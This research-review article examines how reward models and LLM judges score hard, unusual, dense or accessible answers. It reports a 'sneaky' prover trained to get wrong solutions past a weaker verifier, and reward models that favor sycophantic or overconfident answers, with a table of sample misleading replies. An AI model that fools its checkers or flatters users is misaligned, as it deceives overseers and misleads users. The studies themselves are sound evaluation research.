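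This gives dense answers a second disadvantage. An expert may skip steps that other experts can fill in, but a weaker scorer has to reconstruct them before checking the answer. A dense answer that includes every step may be unpleasant to read but fairly easy to check. The scorer is more likely to give a low grade to an answer that skips steps, even if it grades only on correctness.

### Reward models on easy and hard questions

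If reward models struggle to check hard answers, they should be least useful on hard questions. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a pattern that seems to contradict this. They had two small policies answer competition mathematics questions 32 times each, then compared choosing the answer a reward model scored highest with majority voting, which picks the most common final result.

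Li and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels by how often the policy answered them correctly. Majority voting did better than the reward model on easy questions but worse on hard ones. The same pattern held on two other sets of mathematics questions.

Suppose 28 of the 32 answers to an easy question are correct. Majority voting will choose the correct result, but the reward model will fail if it gives the top score to any of the 4 wrong answers. Now suppose only 3 answers to a hard question are correct and 10 share the same wrong result. Majority voting will fail, but the reward model will succeed if it gives the top score to any of the 3 correct answers. The reward model therefore can't do better than majority voting on the easy question or worse on the hard one, even if it is equally good at checking both.

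The result shows that a reward model can recognize some correct answers that the policy rarely produces, but not that it is more accurate on hard questions. "Hard" here also means hard for the policy, which had 3 or 8 billion parameters. The reward models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and special training, so they may have been able to check answers to questions that the policies usually got wrong.

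Li and colleagues also found that the highest-scoring wrong answer to each question usually had a final result that appeared fewer than five times among the samples. They concluded that reward models overrate rare wrong answers, possibly because the training data contain few similar answers. But if most wrong answers are rare, a rare one would often score highest even if the reward model ranked them at random. Still, the finding gives no sign that these reward models strongly favor common results.

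### A calibrated judge on hard mathematics

An uncertain scorer can do less damage if its scores reflect that uncertainty. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) built a judge with about 27 billion parameters that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They used labeled answers to calibrate its estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it rates at 0.8 are correct. The judge is not given a reference answer and doesn't write out any reasoning.

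They used these probabilities as the reward for training a policy with 1.7 billion parameters on 5,584 mathematics problems. On a separate set of 500 problems, the policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% after training with the answer key and only 72.8% after training with random rewards. The judge was about as useful as the answer key on this ordinary mix of problems.

Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained the policy on only the 1,758 problems it had solved in at most 3 of 8 attempts. The table compares accuracy on the same 500 test problems.

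| Training on hard problems | Accuracy after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without an answer key | 74.1% | +1.9 points |
| Answer key | 75.3% | +3.1 points |

The 1.2-point difference could be chance, but the policy trained with the judge also did worse on the training problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor treat this as a real shortfall.

They also tested the judge directly on 4,451 answers to the hard problems. When they asked it to find the first error, its estimate that an answer had no error reached an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.698 for an ordinary judge built on the same language model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

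Asking only whether the final result was correct worked better. With that question, the judge could still often tell correct answers from incorrect ones during training on the hard problems (AUROC 0.89), though not as well as during training on the full set (0.956).

Its probabilities also became too high. They averaged 0.28 on the hard problems, where only 17% of answers were correct. The reward, which included some credit for partial progress, averaged 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for incorrect ones. If these averages replaced the probabilities in the two-term score, correctness would add only 0.64 points, and an accessible wrong answer would usually outscore a dense correct one.

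The judge was similarly overconfident on code and graduate-level science. Among answers it rated above 0.9, 87–94% were correct in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, but only 76% in graduate-level science and 74% in code. Using a hundred labeled examples to adjust the judge's confidence reduced its calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090. But this kind of adjustment can only lower the judge's confidence in all of its confident verdicts, without identifying which ones are wrong.

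The experiment used one small policy and a much larger judge, so many of the hard problems may have been easy for the judge. Developers of the strongest models often have no larger model to use as a judge, so more of their hard problems would be hard for the judge too.

### Answer keys, tests and formal proofs

Developers can avoid some of these problems by using verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the answer. In mathematics, the program usually compares the final result with an answer key. A dense solution with the right result gets full marks, but so does one that reaches it through faulty reasoning. The program can also reject a correct result because of its format. Tan and colleagues found such cases while building JudgeBench and removed them, because a judge might otherwise have chosen an answer for its formatting.

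An answer key can also provide too little information on hard problems. In the training method that Agnihotri and Kapoor used, the policy learns from differences between the rewards of 8 answers to the same problem. Before training, the policy failed all 8 attempts on 823 problems. An answer key gives all of those answers a reward of zero, so the policy learns nothing from them.

Agnihotri and Kapoor gave failed answers partial credit based on how much of the solution came before the first error. To check that their judge was finding real errors, they had the policy finish 800 failed solutions from just before and just after the step the judge flagged. The policy succeeded 13.3% of the time from before the step and 6.9% from after it. When the step was chosen at random, starting before or after it made almost no difference. Training with both the answer key and partial credit raised test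 accuracy to 75.7%, slightly but not reliably above the 75.3% from the answer key alone.

For code, automated tests can run the answer on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, so the scorer doesn't have to trace the code itself. However, the tests cover only the inputs that someone chose. Code that fails on an empty list will pass if no test includes one, and correct code can fail if a test requires a detail that the question never specified.

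Formal proofs offer a stronger guarantee, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A proof checked this way loses no credit for being thousands of lines long or nearly impossible for a person to read. Agnihotri and Kapoor list proofs among the tasks that have no automatic checker, which is true of proofs in ordinary prose.

The difficulty is translating the question into the formal language, where a small mistake can change its meaning. Lean's mathematical library, for example, defines division by zero as zero, so a careless statement about fractions may have an easy proof that doesn't address the original question. The program confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person or a language model still has to judge whether that statement matches the question.

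## Correct answers that use rare methods or contradict common belief

An answer can be easy to read but use a rare method or contradict common belief. A scorer might mark such an answer down if it rewards what is usually correct instead of checking the answer itself. Some older LLM judges did choose familiar answers over correct ones. Training can also neglect rare correct solutions, even when the scorer is perfect. There is much less evidence that current graders penalize unusual correct work. Researchers who compare LLM graders with experts mostly find that the graders are too generous.

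### Familiar knowledge bias

*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "familiar knowledge bias" for a judge's tendency to prefer common knowledge, such as idioms and well-known facts, to an answer that does exactly what the user asked. For example, if a user asks for a new ending to "The early bird catches the worm" in which the bird regrets getting up, a judge with this bias might prefer a wrong answer that just explains the familiar proverb.

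They found this bias by studying the mistakes of six judges, guessing at the causes and testing each guess on more examples. Six kinds of bias held up in these tests, and they assembled 80 pairs of answers to test for them. Twelve of the pairs test familiar knowledge. Each judge saw these 12 pairs in both orders and so gave 24 verdicts.

GPT-4o chose the correct answer 95.8% of the time, Llama 3 70B 75.0%, and GPT-3.5 45.8%, where guessing would score 50%. AutoJ, a model trained for judging, scored 20.8% and was the only one that did clearly worse than guessing. Four reward models ranged from 33.3% to 91.7%. Many of the pairs came from cases that had already fooled a judge, so these scores show that the bias existed but don't measure how often it affected ordinary grading.

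The bias was also hard to remove through training. Park and colleagues made 8,504 training pairs in which the worse answer was attractive but contained a serious error. Adding these pairs raised their own judge's score on familiar knowledge from 75.0% to 83.3%, but one reward model's score fell from 91.7% to 58.3%.

Newer work has mostly measured other biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12, including a tendency to follow majority opinion, but not a preference for familiar knowledge. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) found a bias in the opposite direction, "novelty bias", which is a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. They had a large model search for biases in seven smaller judges by rewriting wrong answers to show a suspected bias and checking whether the judge made more errors. They also found "exact match bias", a preference for answers that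 match the reference exactly, even when a different answer is just as good. However, they counted any increase in errors as evidence of a bias, no matter how small, so some of the biases they list could be due to chance.

### Reward models that hardly need the question

Some reward models for mathematics learn from solutions labeled correct or incorrect instead of from preferences. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested what such models rely on by altering the question or the solution and measuring how much the score changed. The models they tested had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

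Deleting the question changed the scores relatively little. Swapping in a different question changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the original question changed them even more, especially on school arithmetic. Deleting everything in a solution but the final answer changed the scores more than deleting the question or half of the steps.

The smallest reward model chose between solutions almost as well when the question was deleted from its input. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 64.4% on four sets of problems when it answered each question once. The average rose to 66.5% when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers, and to 66.1% when it picked without the question.

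Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score a solution more on its coherence and completeness than on whether it solves the problem. If so, reward models could give a correct solution with an unfamiliar structure a lower score than a solution that follows a common pattern. But part of the result has a less worrying explanation. Solutions often restate the numbers and the goal, so a reward model can infer much of the question from the solution. Changing the numbers had a large effect, which shows that these models did use the question when it conflicted with the solution.

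The experiment also didn't compare common and unusual correct solutions, so a penalty for unusual ones is only an inference. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which reward models that grade each step give too much credit to wrong steps that are fluent and plausible. One cause is that even a failed solution usually has many correct steps before its first mistake, so most of the training labels are positive.

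### How rewarding the average can eliminate a method

Even a small difference in average success could eventually eliminate a rare method. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified model of reasoning called a tree-structured Markov chain. Each state is a claim, such as a sentence or an equation, and the next step depends only on the current state. A solution is a path from a question to an answer. A path is "easy" if the starting model is likely to take every step in it, and "hard" if at least one step is very unlikely.

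Their example is the question of whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11. The easy path compares the digits from left to right, and the hard path does the arithmetic. Both give the right answer. But if the question is whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0, only the arithmetic works.

Bu and colleagues assume that a path's chance of being correct, averaged over all questions of one type, is proportional to how often the starting model takes that path. They base this on a common measure of a question's difficulty, how often a model solves it. If few attempts succeed, the reasoning that works must be rare. The assumption doesn't fit the decimal example very well, because careful arithmetic would answer both questions. It makes more sense if the model often makes arithmetic mistakes.

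Suppose comparing digits succeeds on 90% of questions, and arithmetic succeeds on 30%, including the 10% that comparing digits gets wrong. Under the assumption, the starting model compares digits 75% of the time and does arithmetic the other 25%. Its average accuracy is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%. Reinforcement learning favors steps that do better than this average, so each update makes comparing digits more likely. A policy that always compares digits gets 90%, but it fails on every question that needs arithmetic, which the starting model got right 25% of the time.

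The theorem covers several standard training algorithms. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, enough training pushes the probability of every hard path arbitrarily close to zero. This result depends heavily on the simplifying assumption that the policy can't tell questions of the same type apart. A real language model reads the question and could learn to do the arithmetic whenever it sees a plus sign, so the theorem is most relevant when nothing in the question indicates that the usual method will fail.

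Bu and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-n selection when the scorer rates each path by its average chance of being correct. In the example, such a scorer picks the digit comparison whenever one of the drafts uses it. On a question that needs arithmetic, a single draft succeeds 25% of the time, but the best of four succeeds only 0.4% of the time, because all four drafts must do arithmetic. Some reward models have been found to depend little on the question, which makes this kind of scorer more realistic.

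They also prove that two remedies can preserve hard paths. Developers can reject questions that the policy already answers easily, so that training concentrates on the rest, or keep the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows results from a small simulation with one easy path and three hard ones. The last column is each path's share multiplied by its average success rate.

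| Training | Easy path | Hard paths | Invalid paths | Approximate accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% | 17% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (REINFORCE) | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 69% |
| Rejecting easy questions | 49.6% | 17.4% | 33.0% | 38% |
| Penalty for leaving the starting model | 46.5% | 16.3% | 37.3% | 36% |

Both remedies made hard paths about five times as common as ordinary training did, but they greatly reduced accuracy on a single attempt. They are more useful when a developer can generate many answers and check them. Rejecting easy questions can also erase skills that the training doesn't target. For example, a model trained to compare decimals may start to place version 3.11 of a program before version 3.9. The penalty can preserve such skills.

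Bu and colleagues warn that their results may not apply directly to large models. Their own simulation only partly supports the selection result. Choosing the best-scoring option at each step produced the easy path 99.1% of the time, but choosing among whole solutions barely changed the mix of paths.

### Rare proofs and a perfect checker

Tests on a real language model show a similar loss. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, using Lean's proof checker to score them. The model made 32 attempts at each of 9,600 theorems. For the first 800 theorems, they ranked the correct proofs by their probability under the starting model and checked which ones training had made more likely. Training usually raised the probability of the most likely correct proofs but almost never that of the least likely.

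The trained model did better than the starting model when each had up to 16 attempts at a theorem, but worse when each had several hundred. The checker gave all correct proofs the same reward, so it could not have caused this. He et al. suspect the cause is how the training algorithm updates the model. A model can therefore lose unusual solutions even when the checker is not biased against them.

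Cutting the reward for the most probable correct proofs by up to a quarter reduced the problem. Together with extra updates on each batch, this change raised the number of theorems solved during training from 7,860 to 8,065. The starting model solved 7,707. Accuracy with only one or two attempts fell slightly.

A proof in this experiment may be rare only because it is longer or unusually worded, even if its method is common. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) examines methods more directly by matching correct solutions to the different approaches people have used for the same problem. A model that had mostly used standard approaches to competition problems also found less common ones after training that rewarded rare correct strategies.

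### Grading alternative proofs

The most direct test would be to have a grader score correct proofs that use a different method from the official solution. Several recent studies compare LLM graders with experts, but their averages combine such proofs with ordinary and incorrect ones.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, asked experts to grade 435 proofs for competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7 and told them to credit valid new methods. The table shows the difference between two LLM graders' average marks and the experts'.

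| Material given to the grader | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problem and the proof | +0.92 | +1.03 |
| Reference solution | +0.48 | +0.80 |
| Marking scheme | −0.38 | −0.18 |
| Both | −0.01 | +0.30 |

Both graders were generous without a marking scheme and slightly harsh with only a marking scheme. They may have been harsh because they treated the scheme as a checklist and took marks off proofs that followed another route. They may also have been stricter than the experts about gaps in ordinary proofs, and an average can't distinguish between these explanations.

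The results are similar in university mathematics. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs and told their experts to give full credit to any complete proof, whatever method it used. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 graded up to 0.18 too high on average and Llama 4 Maverick up to 0.36 too high. Either model could still have marked a few unusual proofs too low, and inflated marks for many weak proofs would hide this in the average.

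Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) also found in *RefGrader* that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave weak proofs too many marks. They point out that it is hard to give fair partial credit when the grader can't solve the problem by the method the proof attempts, even if it can solve it another way. Their system therefore collects several reference solutions and grades each proof against the most similar group. This should help with published methods, but not with completely new ones.

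Some tests can't detect a penalty for alternative methods. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) evaluated 20 models and found that none agreed with experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. But they made their 48 main test proofs by inserting errors into reference solutions, so every proof started from the reference solution's method.

People who design grading systems expect that correct answers may be penalized for using unusual methods. When an answer uses a different valid method, the grading prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) instructs the model to match the answer's steps to equivalent items in the marking scheme. A grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) describes the reference as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that an answer can be correct without following it. *Rubricon* (2026) reports an experiment in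 which a language model compared answers with an expert's and turned the flaws it found into new grading criteria. These criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, which could penalize other correct answers.

Human graders sometimes penalize unfamiliar material on purpose. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) instructs graders to mark a proof incorrect if it cites an obscure theorem that they can't immediately find online, though a theorem with a Wikipedia article is acceptable. This is a reasonable defense against invented theorems, but a correct proof that relies on a little-known result would fail.

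### Novelty in automated peer review

Journals and conferences usually want research papers to contain something new, so a scorer that penalizes novelty could do real harm in peer review. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites earlier work that found LLM reviewers weak at assessing novelty, though this doesn't mean that they penalize it.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) describes papers that LLM reviewers repeatedly scored low, although human reviewers had given them about 5 out of 10 and a conference had accepted one of them. It also examines the 15 pairs of human-written and model-written papers whose scores from LLM reviewers differed the most. People preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the model's paper 33.3%. These results show that LLM reviewers can undervalue good human work, but they may do so because of its writing style rather than its originality.

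Tests of creativity don't show a consistent penalty either. In *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026), several LLM grading methods gave mostly high marks for originality. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), four LLM judges were right about only 52–57% of 60 examples of creative writing, which is close to guessing and too inaccurate to reward originality reliably. *OpenNovelty* (2026) tries to make novelty easier to check by finding earlier papers and comparing their full text with each claim.

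### When the popular answer is false

TruthfulQA, a 2022 question set, includes many questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. A simple test would pair a plain true answer with a plain statement of the misconception. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses these questions but, in one test, adds fabricated citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers. That test therefore measures the effect of apparent authority as well as any preference for the popular belief.

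Current judges can probably recognize many famous misconceptions, because their training data also contain the corrections. The risk is likely greater when a specialist field has recently revised its view and most of the available text still repeats the old one. A judge that learned the old view would answer the question incorrectly itself, and Krumdick and colleagues found that judges without a reference answer are much worse at grading such questions.

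### Why some discount is rational

Scoring unusual answers lower is reasonable if they are wrong more often than conventional ones. If 80% of conventional answers and 40% of unusual ones are correct, a scorer that can't check either answer should rate the conventional one higher. Similarly, Bu and colleagues note that their average-based scorer is statistically the best predictor of correctness when the only information available is which path an answer took.

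The discount should matter less as checking improves. The table shows how a scorer should judge an unusual answer that passes a check and a conventional answer that fails it.

| Quality of the check | Chance that the unusual answer is correct | Chance that the conventional answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones | 50% | 73% |
| Passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones | 86% | 31% |

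It is still reasonable for a scorer to prefer the conventional answer if it has only the weak check, but not if it has the strong one. A low score for an unusual correct answer therefore doesn't by itself show that a scorer is biased, since the scorer may have had no good way to check the answer.

The right size for the discount also depends on the question. The conventional answer is usually right on routine questions, but standard methods are much less likely to succeed on a problem that experts have already failed to solve with them. A discount learned from routine questions would be too large for such a problem.

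## When preferring the accessible answer is right

A scorer may be right to favor the more accessible of two answers, even when it accurately identifies both as correct. A reader who can't follow an answer gets little help from it. Clear writing also makes mistakes easier to find. But simplifying an answer can remove a qualification that the reader needed, so the right ranking depends on who is asking and why.

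### One question from a patient and a specialist

Suppose 1% of the people who go for routine screening have a certain disease. The test detects 90% of those who have it and gives a false positive to 9% of those who don't. Someone asks what a positive result means, and there are three possible answers:

- **Plain:** "You probably don't have it, but you need a second test. Of 1,000 people screened, about 98 test positive, and only 9 of those have the disease."
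- **Technical:** "LR+ is 10, so PPV is about 9% at 1% prevalence. For other patients, multiply the pretest odds by 10."
- **Wrong:** "The test catches 90% of cases, so there is a 90% chance of disease."

The plain and technical answers agree, since 9 out of 98 is about 9%. The plain answer is clearly better for a patient, because few patients would know that "PPV" in the technical answer means the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease.

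A specialist would get more from the technical answer. LR+ is the rate of positive results among people with the disease divided by the rate among people without it, here 90% divided by 9%, or 10. If a patient's symptoms already suggested a 10% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 9, the positive result raises the odds to 10 to 9, a 53% chance. The plain answer doesn't give the specialist enough information to work this out.

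If a scorer always preferred plain language, perhaps because lay readers had labeled most of its training data, it would choose the right answer for the patient but the wrong one for the specialist.

Both readers should rank the wrong answer last. A patient who can't follow the technical answer at least knows they don't understand it and can ask a doctor. A patient who reads the wrong answer has no such warning, and text that is easy to read tends to seem truer.

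### Training a model to show its work

Clear steps also help readers who could follow a denser answer. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a school problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. One wrong solution gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. Anyone who compares that step with the question can see that the 5 should be a 3. If the solution had given only "75", readers would have had to solve the problem themselves to check it.

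This example comes from an experiment by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. Both belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family, but the verifier had used about a thousandth of the computing power in its initial training. The problems were school arithmetic with known answers, and each round of training had two stages:

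1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover played one of two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly. As a "sneaky" prover, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly.

The sneaky solutions then became part of the verifier's training data, so the same trick was less likely to work in the next round. The ideal result has two properties, which real models only approximate. "Completeness" means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier accepts them. "Soundness" means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution.

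For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. They then asked 75 people to judge solutions from the different provers, allowing 45 seconds per solution. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

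After the prover-verifier game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy a model gives up to keep its work easy to check.

The easy-to-check solutions were not especially short or elegant. After five rounds, the solution to the problem about Shawna's father was longer than the starting model's because it restated every given fact and showed both multiplications in full.

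These results come from simple problems and a strict time limit, which puts long solutions at a disadvantage. People with ten minutes might have done better with the unusual solutions. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

In a version of the experiment that rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, and not for correctness, training could push the prover's accuracy below 20%, and there was no clear sign that people found the solutions easier to check. The experiment therefore supports rewarding clarity together with correctness, but not using a scorer that simply favors whatever is easiest for it to accept.

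### Can a model avoid the legibility tax?

One way to avoid the legibility tax is to have one model solve the problem and another explain the solution. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained a solver only for correctness. They then trained a "translator" to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them, without changing the final answer.

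On school arithmetic problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A model trained with the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee suggest that part of this gap may be because the ordinary game didn't let the model reason before writing its solution. They ran no tests with people, so it is unclear how much easier the translations were to check.

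A translation can also keep the final answer but misrepresent how the solver reached it. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research in information theory, points out that a clear text may not faithfully represent the verified result. A scorer comparing a dense proof with a clear summary of it needs to check whether the summary gives the same argument.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether a strong model's reasoning helps weaker models. They gave two small models progressively longer parts of the reasoning and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. Across 12 open models, reasoning from the more accurate ones tended to help less (correlation −0.39). But Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the three most accurate models and its reasoning helped the most, so an accurate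 model can still produce legible reasoning.

Short reasoning wasn't necessarily more helpful either. Gemma-3-12B was the most concise of the 12 models but ranked seventh for helpfulness. Roytburg and colleagues also found that the scores of open reward models did not track how much the reasoning helped. A reward model may therefore favor text that looks clear without favoring the steps a weaker reader needs.

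### Proofs that nobody understands

Many mathematicians want more than a correct proof. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified, ideally until students could learn them from a textbook. The medalists worry that a rush of AI solutions leaves no time for this work.

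Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, reports that a website collecting problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has yet volunteered to vouch for them. Tao also finds that AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and hurry through the new ideas. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) adds that AI proofs tend to build from basic principles where a person would cite an established result, and are more likely to differ from the human proof when the proposition is complex.

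Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, argues that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while others have the opposite priorities. Gowers thinks neither attitude is wrong. Two experts in the same field could therefore reasonably disagree about which of two correct proofs is better.

Requiring that a single person be able to follow a whole proof may also be too strict. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians accept its proof even though it runs to thousands of pages, more than any one of them can fully absorb.

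The medalists' argument is a good reason to prefer the more illuminating of two correct proofs, but not to prefer a clear proof that is wrong. The smoothest proof also isn't always the most illuminating. Tao warns that too much polish can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. A proof can be "easy to read and hard to learn from" if it lacks signs of where to slow down, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark in a human-written proof.

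### What a simpler version can lose

Although simplification can change what a text claims, it can also make the text easier to understand. Im and Färber (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, had GPT-4o-mini simplify expert-written summaries of research papers on language technology. Readers with backgrounds in other technical fields compared the two versions and found the simplified one easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgments and simpler in structure in 70.

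Im and Färber did not run significance tests, but the preference is large. It shows which version readers found easier, not whether they understood it correctly. One of the summaries describes a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. The table shows three of the changes.

| Original summary | Simplified summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "86.6% (F1, sentences <= 40 words)" | "an accuracy of 86.6% for sentences up to 40 words long" | F1 combines the share of the parser's output that is right with the share of the right structure that it finds. "Accuracy" could suggest that it parsed 86.6% of the sentences perfectly. |
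| "comparable to that of an unlexicalized PCFG parser" | "similar to another model" | The original compares it with a parser whose grammar rules don't depend on particular words. The simplified version doesn't say what kind of model the other one is. |
| No verdict on the score | "performed quite well" | The simplified version adds praise. |

The model kept the limit of 40 words, so it did not remove every qualification. It also changed some that weren't technical. In another summary, it changed an "arbitrary threshold" for separating good translations from bad ones to "a chosen limit". This removed "arbitrary", an everyday word, and with it the information that the researchers had no particular reason for choosing that value.

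Whether these changes matter depends on the reader. A biologist who wants to know what the parser paper is about loses almost nothing when "F1" becomes "accuracy", but an engineer choosing between parsers could end up comparing two numbers that measure different things. Readers from other fields would probably not notice the difference, so we can't conclude from their preference that the simplified version is safe for the engineer.

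Computer scientists later edited 47 of the summaries, keeping technical terms where accuracy required them. Their versions were slightly harder to read than the model's by a standard readability formula, with a US grade level of 13.0 compared with 12.1. Im and Färber did not test the edited versions on readers, but the difference of less than one grade suggests that keeping necessary terms doesn't have to make a text much harder to read.

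### A criterion and a borderline case

Graders can reasonably use accessibility to choose between answers that are equally correct for the reader's purpose, but not to excuse an error that matters for that purpose. By this standard, the plain answer about screening is better for the patient, and the 90% answer is worse for everyone. The simplified parser summary can be better for the biologist but not for the engineer.

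To follow this rule, a scorer must notice an error, give it enough weight, and judge whether it matters to this reader. The last step can be difficult.

Suppose the patient says only that the test was positive and doesn't mention routine screening. The plain answer is right for people who were screened routinely. But if the patient took the test because of symptoms that already suggested a 10% chance of disease, the positive result raises that chance to 53%, and "You probably don't have it" is wrong. The technical answer covers both cases, but the patient probably can't use it.

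The plain answer is better if the patient only wants to know whether to have a second test, because the missing qualification doesn't change that advice. But if the patient is deciding whether the second test can wait until after a long trip, the omission could delay treatment, so the technical answer is better even though the patient will need a doctor to explain it.

A scorer that sees only the question can't determine whether the person asking had symptoms before the test. It should probably count the omission as an error that matters, because some people who ask will have symptoms, and false reassurance could do them more harm than a confusing answer. But an answer that kept the plain wording and added "If you had symptoms before the test, the chance is much higher" would be better than either answer.

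## What the scoring does to honesty on hard questions

Answering a hard question honestly often means saying that the evidence is thin or that the person asking is mistaken. In recent tests, reward models gave lower scores to correct answers that expressed doubt, and they often favored answers that agreed with a user's mistake. Several experiments have also found that training on such scores makes models less honest, but some of the changes are small, and the best-known experiment had serious flaws.

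### How a scoring error becomes a habit

Suppose a policy gives a popular wrong answer 20% of the time, and the scorer always ranks that answer above the correct one. If a developer samples four answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the developer keeps the wrong answer whenever it appears, which is 59% of the time. If the policy then learns to imitate the kept answers, its rate of giving the wrong answer rises from 20% to 59%. A second round of sampling, ranking and imitation raises it to 97%.

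Real training usually moves more slowly because of the penalty for leaving the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much such training changes sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For a single question,

rise in agreement = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user's mistake. The policy formula used earlier for typical text gives an answer with reward r a weight of exp(r/β). The average weight is m₁ for answers that agree, m₀ for answers that correct the user, and Z for all answers.

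If a biased scorer gives a bonus equal to β for agreeing with a mistake, training raises agreement from 20% to 40% on a question where the starting model is unsure, but only from 1% to 2.7% where it rarely agrees. The bias therefore does the most damage on questions the starting model is unsure about, which are often the hard ones.

Comparing average scores can miss the problem. Because exp(r/β) grows quickly with r, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make m₁ larger than m₀ even if corrections score higher on average.

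### Five kinds of answer that can beat an honest one

Suppose a parent asks whether a new drug will stop a teenager's migraines, and the only trial tested adults. An honest answer would be "Nobody knows yet. Adults in the only trial had about a third fewer migraine days, but it included no teenagers." Each answer below is worse but might get a higher score.

| Failure | Sample answer | Why it might score well |
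|---|---|---|
| False simplicity | "Yes, the drug prevents migraines." | It is clear, and a scorer that doesn't know the trial won't miss its limits. |
| Vagueness | "It may help, depending on individual factors." | Almost no outcome could prove it wrong. |
| Unearned confidence | "Your teenager will have a third fewer migraine days." | It sounds like the answer of someone who knows. |
| Agreement with the reader | "You're right to trust your feeling that it will work." | It pleases a parent who already believes this. |
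| Technical display | "Its neuromodulatory profile supports a favorable adolescent response." | It sounds expert and is hard to check. |

A reward model can favor both vagueness and unjustified confidence. A vague answer such as "It may help" avoids a commitment without admitting ignorance. Reward models that chose the vaguer of two answers about 61% of the time could therefore still penalize an answer that honestly admits doubt, such as "Nobody knows yet."

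### Persuasive agreement against correction

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested whether scorers prefer agreement over truth. Their models are now several generations old, but the experiment is still useful because it varied how hard the mistakes were to recognize. They sorted 266 misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, according to how likely Anthropic's Claude 2 rated each one to be true.

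For each misconception, researchers prepared a correction without an explanation, a correction with one, and an answer that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answer persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

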